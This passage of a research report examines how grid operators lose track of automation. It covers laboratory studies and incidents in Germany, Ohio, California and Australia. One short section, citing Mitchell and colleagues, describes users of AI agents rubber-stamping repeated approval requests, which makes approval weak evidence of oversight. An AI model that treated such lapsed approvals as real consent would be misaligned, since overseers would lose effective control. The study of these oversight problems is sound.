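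In these conditions, a small problem can grow into what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident. A minor event starts a sequence that the crew could recover from at almost any point, but a series of misjudgements and missed signals makes it worse. Reviewers who know the outcome then find it hard to understand how anyone overlooked the decisive reading. Designers often answer that the system performed as designed, but that can be true and still miss the problem, as when an AGC program raises output because of a frozen border reading.

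Woods and Sarter look for the explanation in the coordination between people and machines, and reject both "human error" and "too much automation" as explanations. They accept that people make mistakes, but argue that design, training and time pressure make particular mistakes predictable, so a replacement for the person who made one is just as likely to repeat it.

Automation surprises seem to be common and mostly mild. In a study published in 2017, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that a pilot experiences about three a year. Fewer than one in ten of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Woods and Sarter likewise observed that coordination problems appear readily in simulators, usually have no consequences in service, and contribute to an accident only when other things also go wrong. However, the survey relies on pilots' memory,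 and pilots can report only the mismatches they noticed. They also have frequent chances to notice them, because an aircraft climbs, turns and descends on every flight. Three a year is therefore a poor guide to how often grid operators hold a wrong belief about their automation.

### Experiments on people outside the loop

To engineers, being "in the loop" means taking part in a control loop, where someone observes a process, acts on it and observes the result, rather than just receiving information, as in everyday use. Automation takes over the acting, and often much of the observing. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how this affects people who suddenly have to take the task back.

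Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or choose an answer. The experiment compared five arrangements, from unaided decisions to full automation, and then the expert system failed. People who had worked with more automation had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. Intermediate arrangements, which left people some part in the decision, did less harm than full automation. Automation reduced participants' understanding of the situation but not their perception of the basic data. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people who only follow a machine's decisions shift from active to passive processing and think less about what the information means.

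If that explanation is right, a better view of the data would not be enough to keep control room operators in the loop, because they would also need decisions to make. It also suggests that when telemetry fails after a quiet shift watching AGC, operators may know the last readings well but have a weak grasp of where the grid was heading.

Endsley and Kaber (1999) got more mixed results in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, when they tested more arrangements with 30 people on a changing control task. In normal conditions, participants did best when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered more slowly when it failed. Their situation awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options. Automating one part of a task may free people's attention for the rest, so it matters which part the designer automates.

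In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which more automation gives better results while it works and worse ones when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. The group had tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields.

The experiments used different tasks and scales, so the researchers ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation. A version ranked higher if the automation did more of the work at a given stage or reached a later stage. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers then calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is +1 when a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 when it falls with every step, and around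 zero when there is no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload as participants reported it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The benefit of automation in normal operation is well established, but the harm after a failure is less certain. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. The method also records only the direction of each effect, so an average of −0.34 suggests that people tend to do worse after losing more automation, but not how much worse.

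The researchers found a sharper contrast in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In these experiments, τ was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. However, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and their research teams overlapped.

On the grid, the state estimator and contingency analysis support an operator's decisions, while AGC and the dispatch engine make decisions and carry them out. If the contrast seen in the laboratory holds on the grid, operators should find it harder to replace AGC or the dispatch engine than to manage without the estimator. They would also have less recent practice at doing the work of AGC or the dispatch engine, since they still make many decisions of the kind the estimator supports. This prediction comes from laboratory tasks, and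 all but four of the 18 experiments used students, who had usually learned the task shortly before.

### What happened with professional crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Each of the eight three-person crews carried out realistic procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with each of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. A valve failed to close in every scenario.

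Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they found neither the expected effect on workload nor the expected decline in how well crews handled the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study, published the same year, was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the prediction is about people who lose their automation or receive wrong advice from it, but in the simulator a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. A good aid may well help a crew handle a broken valve, and a more capable one may help more.

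Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the study measured situation awareness. They regard the measure, crews' ratings of how important various plant readings were, as partly a test of general knowledge. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Crews also gave the ratings at the end of each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had happened.

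The study also had only eight crews. With that number, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its typical variation from crew to crew, so the study could easily have missed moderate harm. The small sample is a less convincing explanation for the rise in situation awareness than the choice of measure, because the rise was large enough to detect and went in the opposite direction from the prediction.

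Wickens and colleagues also noted that the study did not measure performance in normal conditions, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in normal conditions and during failures. They added that crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these self-ratings little weight because performance did not get worse. The ratings are at least evidence of what the crews felt, and crews who feel out of touch may compensate by working harder or checking more.

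Other differences between the studies could matter just as much. Licensed operators know their plant far better than students know a task they have just learned, and three people can correct one another. The crews worked through a procedure and had no competing task. After the first faulty valve, they probably expected trouble in the next scenario, unlike a night shift that has gone months without a failure.

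Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts go beyond this experiment. In their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they presented four studies that had led them to lose faith in predictions based on levels of automation. In a reply to Kaber, who had defended such predictions with reservations, they argued that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind. On that view, researchers would have to study complex workplaces directly and build design principles from what they found there, because adding more students to laboratory experiments would not help.

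Automation can surprise experienced professionals too. In a 2005 study, Metzger and Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it was reliable. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than by hand, though the difference could have been chance (p = 0.14). Wickens and colleagues also point to aviation accident reports, which often name loss of awareness as a possible cause in highly trained crews. Such reports can show that experts lose awareness, but not how often, because nobody writes an accident report when the crew takes over smoothly.

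These experiments don't show how grid operators would perform in a telemetry failure, because the conditions differ. Participants in the laboratory studies took over a task by hand, which they could do only because they could still see it. The nuclear crews had a broken valve, but their aid and instruments worked. In a telemetry failure, the operator loses the instruments while much of the automation keeps running. Passive monitoring may already have weakened the operator's understanding, and the missing data then make it hard to rebuild. The two effects probably add up, but these experiments varied only the first.

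### Does "lost situation awareness" explain anything?

The argument over the nuclear study was partly about whether two research groups were measuring the same thing. Dekker and Hollnagel raised a more basic objection in 2004, arguing that situation awareness and related ideas such as complacency are folk models, everyday labels that sound like explanations. For example, investigators might say that an operator missed a tripped line because of lost situation awareness, then cite the missed line as evidence that awareness was lost. Such an explanation can fit any accident and is almost impossible to refute.

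Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance, and that many experiments had done so. In one common method, the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, and asks participants what is happening and what will happen next. Researchers collect these answers before they test performance, so they can find that the answers don't predict it. Endsley and Kiris followed this logic when they compared people's awareness with the time they took to decide after the expert system failed.

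The reply answers the circularity objection for experiments. It helps less with accident investigations, where nobody paused the event to question the operator. An investigator who writes that an operator with a frozen screen lost situation awareness is right that the operator's belief was false. But the phrase draws attention away from the RTU, which kept sending an old value flagged as good, and it doesn't show what another operator could have done with the same screen.

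Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two accounts of surprise that follow from this dispute. One measures the individual's cognition against a norm, such as the true state of the aircraft. The other starts from sensemaking, the way people and their instruments together produce an interpretation, and explains why that interpretation seemed reasonable at the time. De Boer and Dekker (2017) compared the two using survey data from pilots and found that the sensemaking account fitted well.

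Each account helps with a different part of a telemetry failure. If the screen marks data as missing and the operator still assumes that AGC is holding the area in balance, the individual account helps identify a remedy, such as practice at projecting without an estimator. If the data are frozen and flagged as good, the operator's reading of the screen is reasonable and more vigilance would not change it much, so the remedy has to come from a heartbeat, a plausibility check or a colleague at the other end of the line. An investigator can use the measure that Endsley and others developed without ending the inquiry at low awareness.

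### The same argument about AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out many steps with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of these agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them on software developers and office workers, so it supports the comparison with older automation but doesn't test it in a control room.

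An agent can surprise its user partly because it produces intermediate steps faster than the user can review them, much as a dispatch engine outpaces its operator. The usual safeguard is to make the agent ask for approval before certain actions. Mitchell and colleagues report that users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is a new form of the vigilance problem. An approval is then only weak evidence that the user understood the action.

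Experienced people also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. When telemetry fails, a grid operator can still see the dispatch engine's targets but not the generators' actual outputs, and faces the same temptation to assume that the outputs match the targets.

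## What happens when nobody notices that the data have failed?

For 44 hours in January 2019, automatic generation control (AGC) in Germany balanced its area using frozen readings from four cross-border lines. Competent staff looked for the fault and checked the right controller on the first evening, but found nothing wrong with it. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* reconstructs the case hour by hour. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's grid operators, so the industry was investigating itself, but the report openly describes the checks that failed.

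### Frozen readings on the German border, January 2019

At 13:25 on 9 January, a telecommunication link failed between the Austrian substation of St. Peter and the German substation of Simbach. The link carried readings for four 220 kV lines to TenneT, one of the companies that run the German grid. German wind farms were producing 34 GW that windy day, and 723 MW was flowing to Austria over the four lines. The equipment sent a new reading only when the value changed, so the failed link looked the same as a steady flow, and TenneT's automatic generation control (AGC) kept using 723 MW.

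That number was correct when it froze. Then the wind dropped, and at some point on 10 January the wind farms were producing only 4 GW. Exports over the four lines shrank and then reversed, until Germany was importing up to 330 MW. AGC still counted 723 MW of exports, so it calculated a false surplus and lowered power plant output to remove it. This left the area short by up to 1,000 MW while its area control error (ACE) looked normal. TenneT also passed the frozen readings to Amprion, which calculates the balance for all of Germany, so the national figure was wrong too.

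AGC in other countries left Germany to correct the shortage, and governors could stop the fall in frequency but not reverse it. Frequency therefore stayed low, by about 30 millihertz (0.03 Hz) on average.

ENTSO-E estimates that continental Europe's power balance shifts by about 27,000 MW for each hertz that frequency deviates. An error of 1,000 MW should lower frequency by about 37 mHz, yet the lasting deviation had reached about 60 mHz by the evening of 10 January. A chronic shortage of about 83 MW in the area formed by Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro accounts for only 3 mHz more. Either the grid responded less strongly than ENTSO-E estimates, or other imbalances added to the error from the frozen readings. The operators nevertheless concluded that TenneT's measurements were the only cause of the lasting deviation.

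A shift of 30 mHz is hard to see because grid frequency constantly fluctuates, but it is easier to notice in clocks that count the grid's cycles, which lose about two seconds an hour at that deviation. By 10:00 on 10 January, more than 20 hours after the link failed, grid time was 43 seconds slow. Amprion, which was monitoring frequency for the whole continental grid, noticed the deviation at about that time and used recorded curves to trace it back to the previous day.

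Frequency swings around the hour because power plants change their output in steps when a new hourly market schedule begins, while demand changes smoothly. At 21:02 that evening, one of these swings added to the lasting deviation and frequency fell to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation in continental Europe since 2006. In France, an automatic scheme disconnected factories that had agreed to this by contract, cutting demand by 1,250 MW within 5 seconds and about 1,700 MW within 30. At 21:06, Amprion disconnected another 124 MW by hand. Without the lasting deviation, the swing would have been about 130 mHz, less than the 168 mHz that an evening swing had reached in February 2018.

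Serbia's grid operator had helped without knowing the cause. It saw frequency falling and kept generating from a 300 MW pumped-storage unit that it had planned to disconnect.

A public summary by ENTSO-E states that the security of supply was never endangered and that frequency was in the alert range for nine seconds. The alert state begins only after frequency has been more than 100 mHz off for five minutes, so frequency was off by that much for 5 minutes and 9 seconds that evening. According to the full report, however, almost all of the reserve that responds automatically to frequency was already in use, and the grid could not have withstood another large disturbance without further measures such as cutting off more customers.

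### Why competent checks found nothing

TenneT's AGC had a main and a backup input for each line, but equipment upstream had split the one reading from St. Peter to supply both. At 17:00 on 10 January, Amprion telephoned and asked TenneT to check its ACE and its controller's inputs. TenneT's staff did not suspect the inputs because the main and backup values were identical, but they would have been identical even if the reading was wrong.

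ENTSO-E found that the staff took longer to discover the failure because they believed there were duplicate measurements and links. If they had known that the AGC depended on a single reading, they would have had more reason to compare it with one from the other end of the line.

The error was visible only in the frequency. Watching the ACE more closely would not have revealed it, because AGC brings the computed ACE close to zero even when an input is wrong.

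The two coordination centres, Amprion for the north and Swissgrid for the south, could compare all the areas. When every reading is correct, the border flows cancel in the sum of all the ACEs and only the frequency terms remain:

Σ ACE = K_total × Δf = 27,000 × (−0.03) = −810 MW

A low frequency should therefore come with a clearly negative sum. An error of +810 MW in one area's export reading would bring the sum to zero, and the centres calculated a sum that was even higher than that. This made no sense to them, so they worked out that at least one operator must be feeding its controller a wrong schedule or measurement. They had worked this out by 15:30 on 10 January, but finding out which operator it was took another 18 hours.

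At 23:00, TenneT called all its neighbours and compared the flow on every border line by telephone. The values matched, but the check missed the fault because TenneT's staff did not use the frozen readings, which only AGC depended on. They read out other, working measurements of the four lines from their SCADA, including some from Simbach. The state estimator and load-flow calculations also used these measurements and gave correct results throughout.

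No alarm covered this fault. The continent's procedure for large frequency deviations starts when frequency has been off by more than 50 mHz for 15 minutes, so an average deviation of 30 mHz could continue indefinitely without starting it. Another procedure used grid time, with a threshold at 20 seconds and a second at 60 seconds for additional measures. ENTSO-E later considered these too slow and recommended, among other things, that control systems detect frozen inputs to AGC.

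At 08:00 on 11 January, TenneT's staff compared the AGC inputs with the load-flow values for the same lines and found that they disagreed. TenneT had had all the information needed for this comparison since the first afternoon. Its staff corrected the fault at 09:37, and participants in a teleconference later that morning confirmed that the lasting deviation had gone.

### Silent alarms in Ohio, August 2003

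The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost track of its grid on 14 August 2003, in the hours before a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Measurements kept arriving, but the alarms had stopped.

FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. Soon afterwards, the alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new events piled up until they overflowed the program's memory. FirstEnergy's energy management system (EMS) had no alarm for this failure. At first, the rest of the EMS worked normally and sent correct data to neighbouring companies and to the Midwest ISO (MISO), the region's reliability coordinator. If the operators had known about the failure, they could have paged through the displays to look for changes themselves, though this would have been slow.

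The operators didn't know that the data had failed, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order, as it would on almost any other day. When they compared what callers told them with the silent alarm list, they trusted the list over the callers.

| Time | Event or call | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP asks about a line that tripped and reclosed at 14:27 | Operators have seen nothing. They discuss the call at 14:51 but do not pursue it |
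| 15:05 | A first major line trips | None |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from a relay at its end of the line | An operator replies that there have been no alarms and sees no problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line trips | None |
| 15:35 | Power plants and another control centre begin to report spikes and triggered fault recorders | Operators suspect a fault on someone else's system |
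| 15:36 | MISO warns about the possible loss of the line that tripped at 15:32 | Operators still do not recognise the emergency |
| 15:41 | The line that AEP had asked about trips for good | None at first |
| 15:42 | A nuclear plant reports more voltage swings | An operator tells the computer staff that the EMS is not updating |
| 15:45 | AEP reports more overloads | Operators recognise that the line's breakers are open |

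The three major lines were carrying flows within their emergency ratings, but they tripped because they touched overgrown trees. An operator who happened to open the relevant line diagram would have seen the change in the breakers. A map board on the wall might have shown it to the whole room, but FirstEnergy did not have one.

The false reassurance also misled the callers. After FirstEnergy had twice found nothing wrong, because a software fault had left its alarm list empty, AEP decided at 15:20 to treat its own correct relay and fault-recorder data as a "fluke" and began looking for a defect in its equipment.

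Outside reports could also mislead. At 15:45, a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line strike a tree but named the wrong line. The operator checked that line, saw power flowing on it, and became more confused.

FirstEnergy's computer staff had received automatic pages since 14:20, when several of the EMS's remote terminals failed. At 14:41, the server that hosted the alarm program also failed, triggering another page. Its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Some screens then took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid value, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed. The staff had restarted the main server by 15:08. Its diagnostics listed every process as running, but the alarm program was still frozen, and nobody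 asked the operators whether alarms had come back.

At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers". This is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the failure. Staff discussed a full restart, the only real fix, but the operators judged the grid too precarious to go without what remained of the EMS during the restart.

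Even after the operators realised that the computers had failed, they did not know the state of the grid. At 15:56, when PJM called about a dangerous overload on another FirstEnergy line, they still believed that the main problem was on AEP's system. The overloaded line tripped at 16:06 and set off the cascade. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, by about 15:46 the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late. Simulations indicate that cutting off customers there before 15:41 would have kept the line in service, so the lost hour and a half probably mattered a great deal.

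MISO should have provided a second check, but its state estimator was also not working properly. An analyst had switched off the trigger that ran it every five minutes, fixed a bad input, and then gone to lunch, forgetting to switch the trigger back on. MISO discovered this at about 14:40. The estimator then failed to solve because its model showed a line in southern Ohio as in service when it had tripped. MISO did not obtain a valid contingency analysis until 15:41, just as FirstEnergy lost its third line.

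NERC's report on the blackout attributes it to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and does not name the alarm failure as a cause. FirstEnergy had left its operators badly prepared. They worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs, and had no simulator training for emergencies. But an operator in a better-run control room would also have started with an empty alarm list and no indication that the alarm program had stopped. In 2016, NERC published another case of alarm software failing, in which a character limit in a SCADA database stopped the software from processing alarms and events.

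### Frozen screens and a missing input

*Loss of Monitoring due to a “Half Failed” High Availability Switch Pair* (Hatch, NERC, 2023) describes a more visible fault, caused by a half-failed network switch. The operators noticed that their EMS screens had frozen and no new data were coming in. The firewalls behind the faulty switch stayed active until staff changed them over by hand.

Monitoring came back only when the company moved its EMS network to the backup control centre. The company staffs both centres around the clock, so nobody had to travel there while the screens were frozen. PJM (2025) draws a similar lesson from a later failure and recommends assigning staff to the backup centre during routine operations. Hatch also advises testing redundant equipment when it is partly broken, because the handover would have worked in a test where the switch had failed completely.

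The other NERC case, LL20170401, concerns the software that decides which power plants run and how much they produce. NERC does not name the company, but it is almost certainly the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), because the details closely match an event there on 9 November 2016. Hackman explains in *Lessons Learned Summary* (2017) that a faulty data definition caused incomplete data to reach the software. The software kept issuing instructions, and the data never froze on a screen.

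Traweek (2017) gives CAISO's timeline in *November 9, 2016 Frequency Event*. CAISO's 15-minute market last ran successfully at 11:00. Later runs failed on inconsistent inputs, and the market continued with the forward results of the 11:00 run, which extended only to 13:00. It had no results for the hour after 13:00, and the software treated the missing results as a decision to take plants out of service. At 12:23, a bad run produced 313 start-ups and many shutdowns for the hour after 13:00.

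Operators began trying to block the instructions at about 12:30 and telephoned plants to cancel those already sent, but they could not catch them all. At 13:33, the market software sent instructions to cut about 2,500 MW, an error that CAISO (2016) acknowledged the following month. Plants responded automatically, and their output fell by about 1,900 MW in 11 minutes, according to WIRAB's *Role of the Reliability Coordinator and Balancing Authorities in the Western Interconnection* (2017). By 13:45, ACE was −3,227 MW and frequency was 59.834 Hz, against a normal 60. The reliability coordinator ordered CAISO to cut off 1,000 MW of customers. It withdrew the order seven minutes later because an emergency dispatch of 1,540 MW, begun at 13:42, was taking effect. CAISO recovered without cutting anyone off.

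The operators knew for an hour before the worst of it that the instructions were wrong, but their controls made it hard to intervene. The "abort" button worked fully only if they pressed it before a countdown ended. After that, it stopped the instruction from reaching the plant but still passed it to the market software, which then calculated as though the plant would follow it. The software was also slow to account for changes that operators arranged by telephone, which caused a similar mismatch. An automatic block on extreme dispatches did not cover start-ups and shutdowns, and the displays were slow to respond. Hackman's lessons include a requirement that a system operator or a plant operator should be able to override automated dispatch signals.

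As a remedy, CAISO planned to make the software fall back on the previous good solution when its data were poor. In Germany, the error was using the last value received. An old schedule is a sensible substitute for a missing one over the next hour, but a day-old border reading can have the wrong sign.

### How each fault came to light

| Case | First sign that operators recognised | Time from failure to recognition |
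|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2019 | Low frequency and slow grid time | About 20½ hours, then another 23½ to find and correct the cause |
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Repeated calls that contradicted the screens, and displays that did not update | 88 minutes |
| Half-failed switch | Whole screens without new data | Not published; monitoring was lost for over 30 minutes |
| California, 2016 | Undesirable start-ups and shutdowns | About 7 minutes after the bad run, 90 after the last good one |

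In Europe and Ohio, operators learned of the fault from a source that did not depend on the failed equipment. Frequency reflects the real balance of the grid regardless of what any area's AGC calculates, and AEP's relay worked independently of FirstEnergy's alarm program. But an independent source was not enough. TenneT had correct readings of the four lines all along, and FirstEnergy's operators received correct reports from 14:32 onwards.

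Before acting on outside evidence, operators needed it to be specific and needed a reason to doubt their own display. Nobody could dispute the frequency, but it is the same across the whole continent, so it could not show which country's data were bad. AEP telephoned FirstEnergy's operators about a specific line and minute, but they could dismiss the report because their screen seemed to contradict it.

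Smaller failures also seem to have been harder to notice. A screen on which everything stops is hard to overlook, but four wrong readings among thousands of correct ones stayed hidden for almost two days, partly because everything around them worked. Operators recognized the failure fastest in California, where the faulty output was a list of orders that any experienced operator could see was absurd. That case also shows that a quick diagnosis helps little if the operator cannot stop the orders.

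With four cases that differ in almost every other respect, this comparison suggests where to look and proves nothing about which factor mattered most.

### What incident reports leave out

Investigators could reconstruct FirstEnergy's afternoon in detail because the company recorded its telephone lines, but they could not settle some basic points about who knew what. An operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, which would mean that somebody noticed at once, but the task force could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. It also could not establish how the control room learned that AGC had stopped when the servers failed. The European report lists who called whom and which values they compared. It has much less on what the people at TenneT had in front of them at the time, or how many other explanations they were considering that evening.

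Reports also can't isolate the effect of the data failure. In Ohio, for example, it coincided with overgrown trees, poorly trained operators and a coordinator without a working state estimator. The simulations show what would have happened if FirstEnergy had cut demand in time, but not whether operators with working alarms would have decided to do so.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns faults that never became incidents. The January 2019 fault came to light because wind generation fell by 30 GW, which moved the true flow far from the frozen reading of 723 MW. If the weather had held, that reading might have stayed roughly right until someone repaired the link. A smaller error could also go unnoticed for a long time. According to ENTSO-E, a 100 MW error in a border reading shifts Europe's frequency by less than 4 mHz, which would not stand out from ordinary daily fluctuations.

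Frozen readings that operators spot early are missing for a different reason. NERC publishes lessons from events that companies thought worth sharing, and its mandatory reports start at 30 minutes of total loss. An operator who distrusts a flat trend after ten minutes and asks a technician to restart the RTU leaves at most a maintenance ticket. Neither NERC source counts these cases, so nobody can use them to work out what share of such faults operators catch in time.

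## How do operators find out what the automation is doing once the data are gone?

When operators know that their telemetry has failed, they telephone power plants and other control rooms, watch the grid's frequency, read neighbours' measurements, and send people to substations. Most of these sources show only the effects of automation, such as a change in frequency or in the flow on a border line, so operators have to work out which device caused the change. A person at the plant or substation can often say what the device did, but asking takes longer.

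On 24 January 2021, AEMO's operators had to run Australia's eastern and southern grid this way across five states. Both of their control rooms, in New South Wales and Queensland, lost their SCADA for about an hour.

### The Australian outage of 24 January 2021

Four days earlier, AEMO had reported a possible software bug to its supplier, GE. GE recommended a patch the next day. AEMO planned to install it in March, because nobody yet knew what set off the bug or that an error on a standby server could disable the main one.

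At 13:44 on 24 January, an operator silenced a repeating alarm and sent the command again about 25 seconds later, which was normal practice. The system copied the commands to the other control room, so that both would hold the same data and AEMO would be protected if it lost one site, and then from the main server at each site to its standby. The copies reached the standby servers corrupted, and the programs that process alarms crashed. They restarted after the first crash but not the second. The main servers kept trying to copy data across, queues built up, and SCADA programs began to shut down intermittently at both sites.

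| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:47 | The SCADA heartbeat in Queensland shows a delay of 15.7 seconds. No alarm sounds |
| 13:49 | The heartbeat in New South Wales shows a delay of 3.2 seconds. No alarm sounds |
| 13:56 | AGC signals to the power company Snowy Hydro begin to arrive late, by the company's later account |
| 14:08 | The control room receives its first alarm, for an intermittent loss of the data path between the sites |
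| 14:11 | Short interruptions in the SCADA data begin |
| 15:17 | Operators call in support staff. Snowy Hydro reports the late signals |
| 15:30 | Snowy Hydro reports that the problem is getting worse |
| 15:46 | Operators find all SCADA data suspect, missing or very slow |
| 16:33 | AEMO notifies the market |
| 16:41 | Staff stop a program on the Queensland standby server, and data begin to update |
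| 16:45 | SCADA is back to normal in Queensland |
| 16:56 | The New South Wales servers are working again as a backup |

The first heartbeat delay came 119 minutes before the complete failure. (AEMO's summary gives the interval as 81 minutes, which doesn't match its own clock times.) An alarm on that delay would have given staff nearly two hours to find the fault while most of the data were still good, and AEMO decided afterwards to install one.

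Without that alarm, the operators noticed the problem when frequency traces on their screens kept failing and the clock in the energy management system (EMS) paused. A stopped clock is better evidence of a problem than an unchanging power flow reading, because a clock should never stop. But the data had been dropping out for more than an hour by then, and the control room did not specifically monitor short interruptions.

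Snowy Hydro saw the same fault as a recipient of the AGC signals. AGC sends plants a new signal every four seconds, so recipients can detect a delay that the sender may not see. Snowy Hydro's report reached AEMO's support desk 81 minutes after the delays began, in the same minute that the control room called for help, so it came too late to serve as an early warning. Plants can probably detect some failures of central automation before the control room does, but their staff need to know that late signals should be reported, and to whom.

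At 15:46, the operators could not solve the problem by switching control rooms, as they had in January 2020, because Queensland had the same fault. They asked plants in every region to leave AGC and follow the market system's targets by hand. They also asked plants to report if they could not follow a target, if a generating unit changed significantly, or if they saw an abnormal frequency. AEMO asked the transmission companies to watch for changes in frequency, voltage and line loading, and for unplanned outages.

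The transmission companies could do this because their own SCADA was working. AEMO receives substation data through the companies that own the equipment, and those companies had lost only the data that AEMO normally sends back. AEMO could therefore no longer see the grid, but the people it telephoned could each still see part of it.

### Estimating what the plants were doing

Taking the plants off AGC left the operators with less to find out. A plant under AGC moves every few seconds in response to signals that may be late or wrong. A plant whose staff follow a published target by hand should be close to that target, apart from its governor's response, which an operator can estimate from frequency. At 50.15 Hz, for example, a 500 MW generator with a target of 400 MW and 5% droop should be producing about 370 MW. This estimate holds only if the generator has reached its target and has room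 to move, and only the plant's staff can confirm either.

During the January 2021 outage, AEMO's operators could still see frequency on a backup display independent of SCADA. AEMO had added the display after an incident in October 2019, when staff accidentally installed an update on the live system and froze all SCADA data for 14 minutes. In the 2021 outage, frequency began rising at about 16:20 and peaked at around 50.16 Hz. It stayed above 50.15 Hz for about four seconds and did not fall below 49.9 Hz, so it remained within the Australian standard.

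With most plants off AGC, governors provided much of the frequency control. An operator could only have roughly estimated their combined response, which AEMO later put at up to 1,157 MW. If all 29.1 GW of capacity that had at least partly adopted the governor settings had been running with 5% droop, a 0.15 Hz rise would have lowered output by about 1,750 MW. That is about 50% more than AEMO's figure, presumably because some of those plants were not running or had only partly adopted the settings.

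AEMO's arrangement also relied on plants reporting only exceptions. A plant that was following its targets did not have to call, so the operators could take silence to mean that it was following them. This saves a lot of telephone time but has the same weakness as an RTU that reports only on change. A plant may be silent because its staff have nothing to report, because they have missed a problem, or because its telephone has failed. A short routine call at a fixed time would distinguish the last case from the other two.

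### Which plants were still on AGC?

The operators had asked the plants to leave AGC but could not rely on their own systems to confirm that the plants had done so. AEMO's market data show no units on AGC in the five-minute interval ending at 15:50, then 58 units for the next three intervals, 37 for the two after that, and two at 16:20. The 58 units are unlikely to have left AGC and come back within minutes just as AEMO was asking them to leave. AEMO regards the data from this period as suspect.

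The uncertainty also affected the market. AEMO buys a service called regulation, in which plants follow AGC's signals to correct small imbalances. It can buy this only from units that its system shows as on AGC. Between 15:55 and 16:15, the market system bought regulation from units that may no longer have been following the signals. From 16:20 to 16:45, it showed almost no units as available and issued no instructions for the service. The price of regulation to raise output rose from about A$34 per megawatt-hour at 16:00 to A$7,892 at 16:40.

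Similar errors had occurred during smaller faults. On 6 January 2021, an operator's mistake caused the EMS to change servers. The system marked the status of the AGC units as suspect, and the market bought no regulation for two intervals. In April 2020, there was no regulation for an hour after a planned change between control rooms. Moving control back after six minutes did not help, and the service returned only when staff restarted AGC by hand. AEMO then gave the control room an additional monitor for AGC's status. Such a monitor helps when only AGC fails. When the SCADA data are also bad, an operator has to contact the plant to find out whether it is following AGC.

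What operators learn by telephone can go out of date quickly. On the afternoon of 16 February 2021, all SCADA communication links failed and every generating unit came off AGC. The server process detected the fault and restarted by itself. Some links were already back when the market system recorded which units were available for the interval ending at 16:40, and 27 units had returned while 49 had not. The available mainland units could provide 142 MW of regulation to raise output, short of the required 170 MW, and the price reached the market cap of A$15,000. Operators could not have kept track by telephone because units were returning faster than anyone could have called them.

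### How old ratings cut generation in Queensland

The dispatch engine ran throughout the January outage, filling gaps in its data with old values and estimates. One old value was the rating of a line between Raglan and Larcom Creek in central Queensland. The engine limits the flow on this line so that it won't overload if either of two other lines trips. The engine normally receives the rating by telemetry, but during the outage it kept the last good value.

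From 16:10, one of the limits restricted generation in every five-minute interval until SCADA came back. The engine lowered the output targets of several Queensland generators, which left the region with less low-priced supply. In the interval ending at 16:35, the price rose to A$2,173 per megawatt-hour. In the next interval, the engine could not satisfy either of the limits based on the old rating, and the price reached A$15,000.

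AEMO says only that the outage "likely affected" these limits. The limits stopped restricting generation at 16:45, when SCADA returned to normal, which supports AEMO's view but doesn't show how far the old rating was from the true one.

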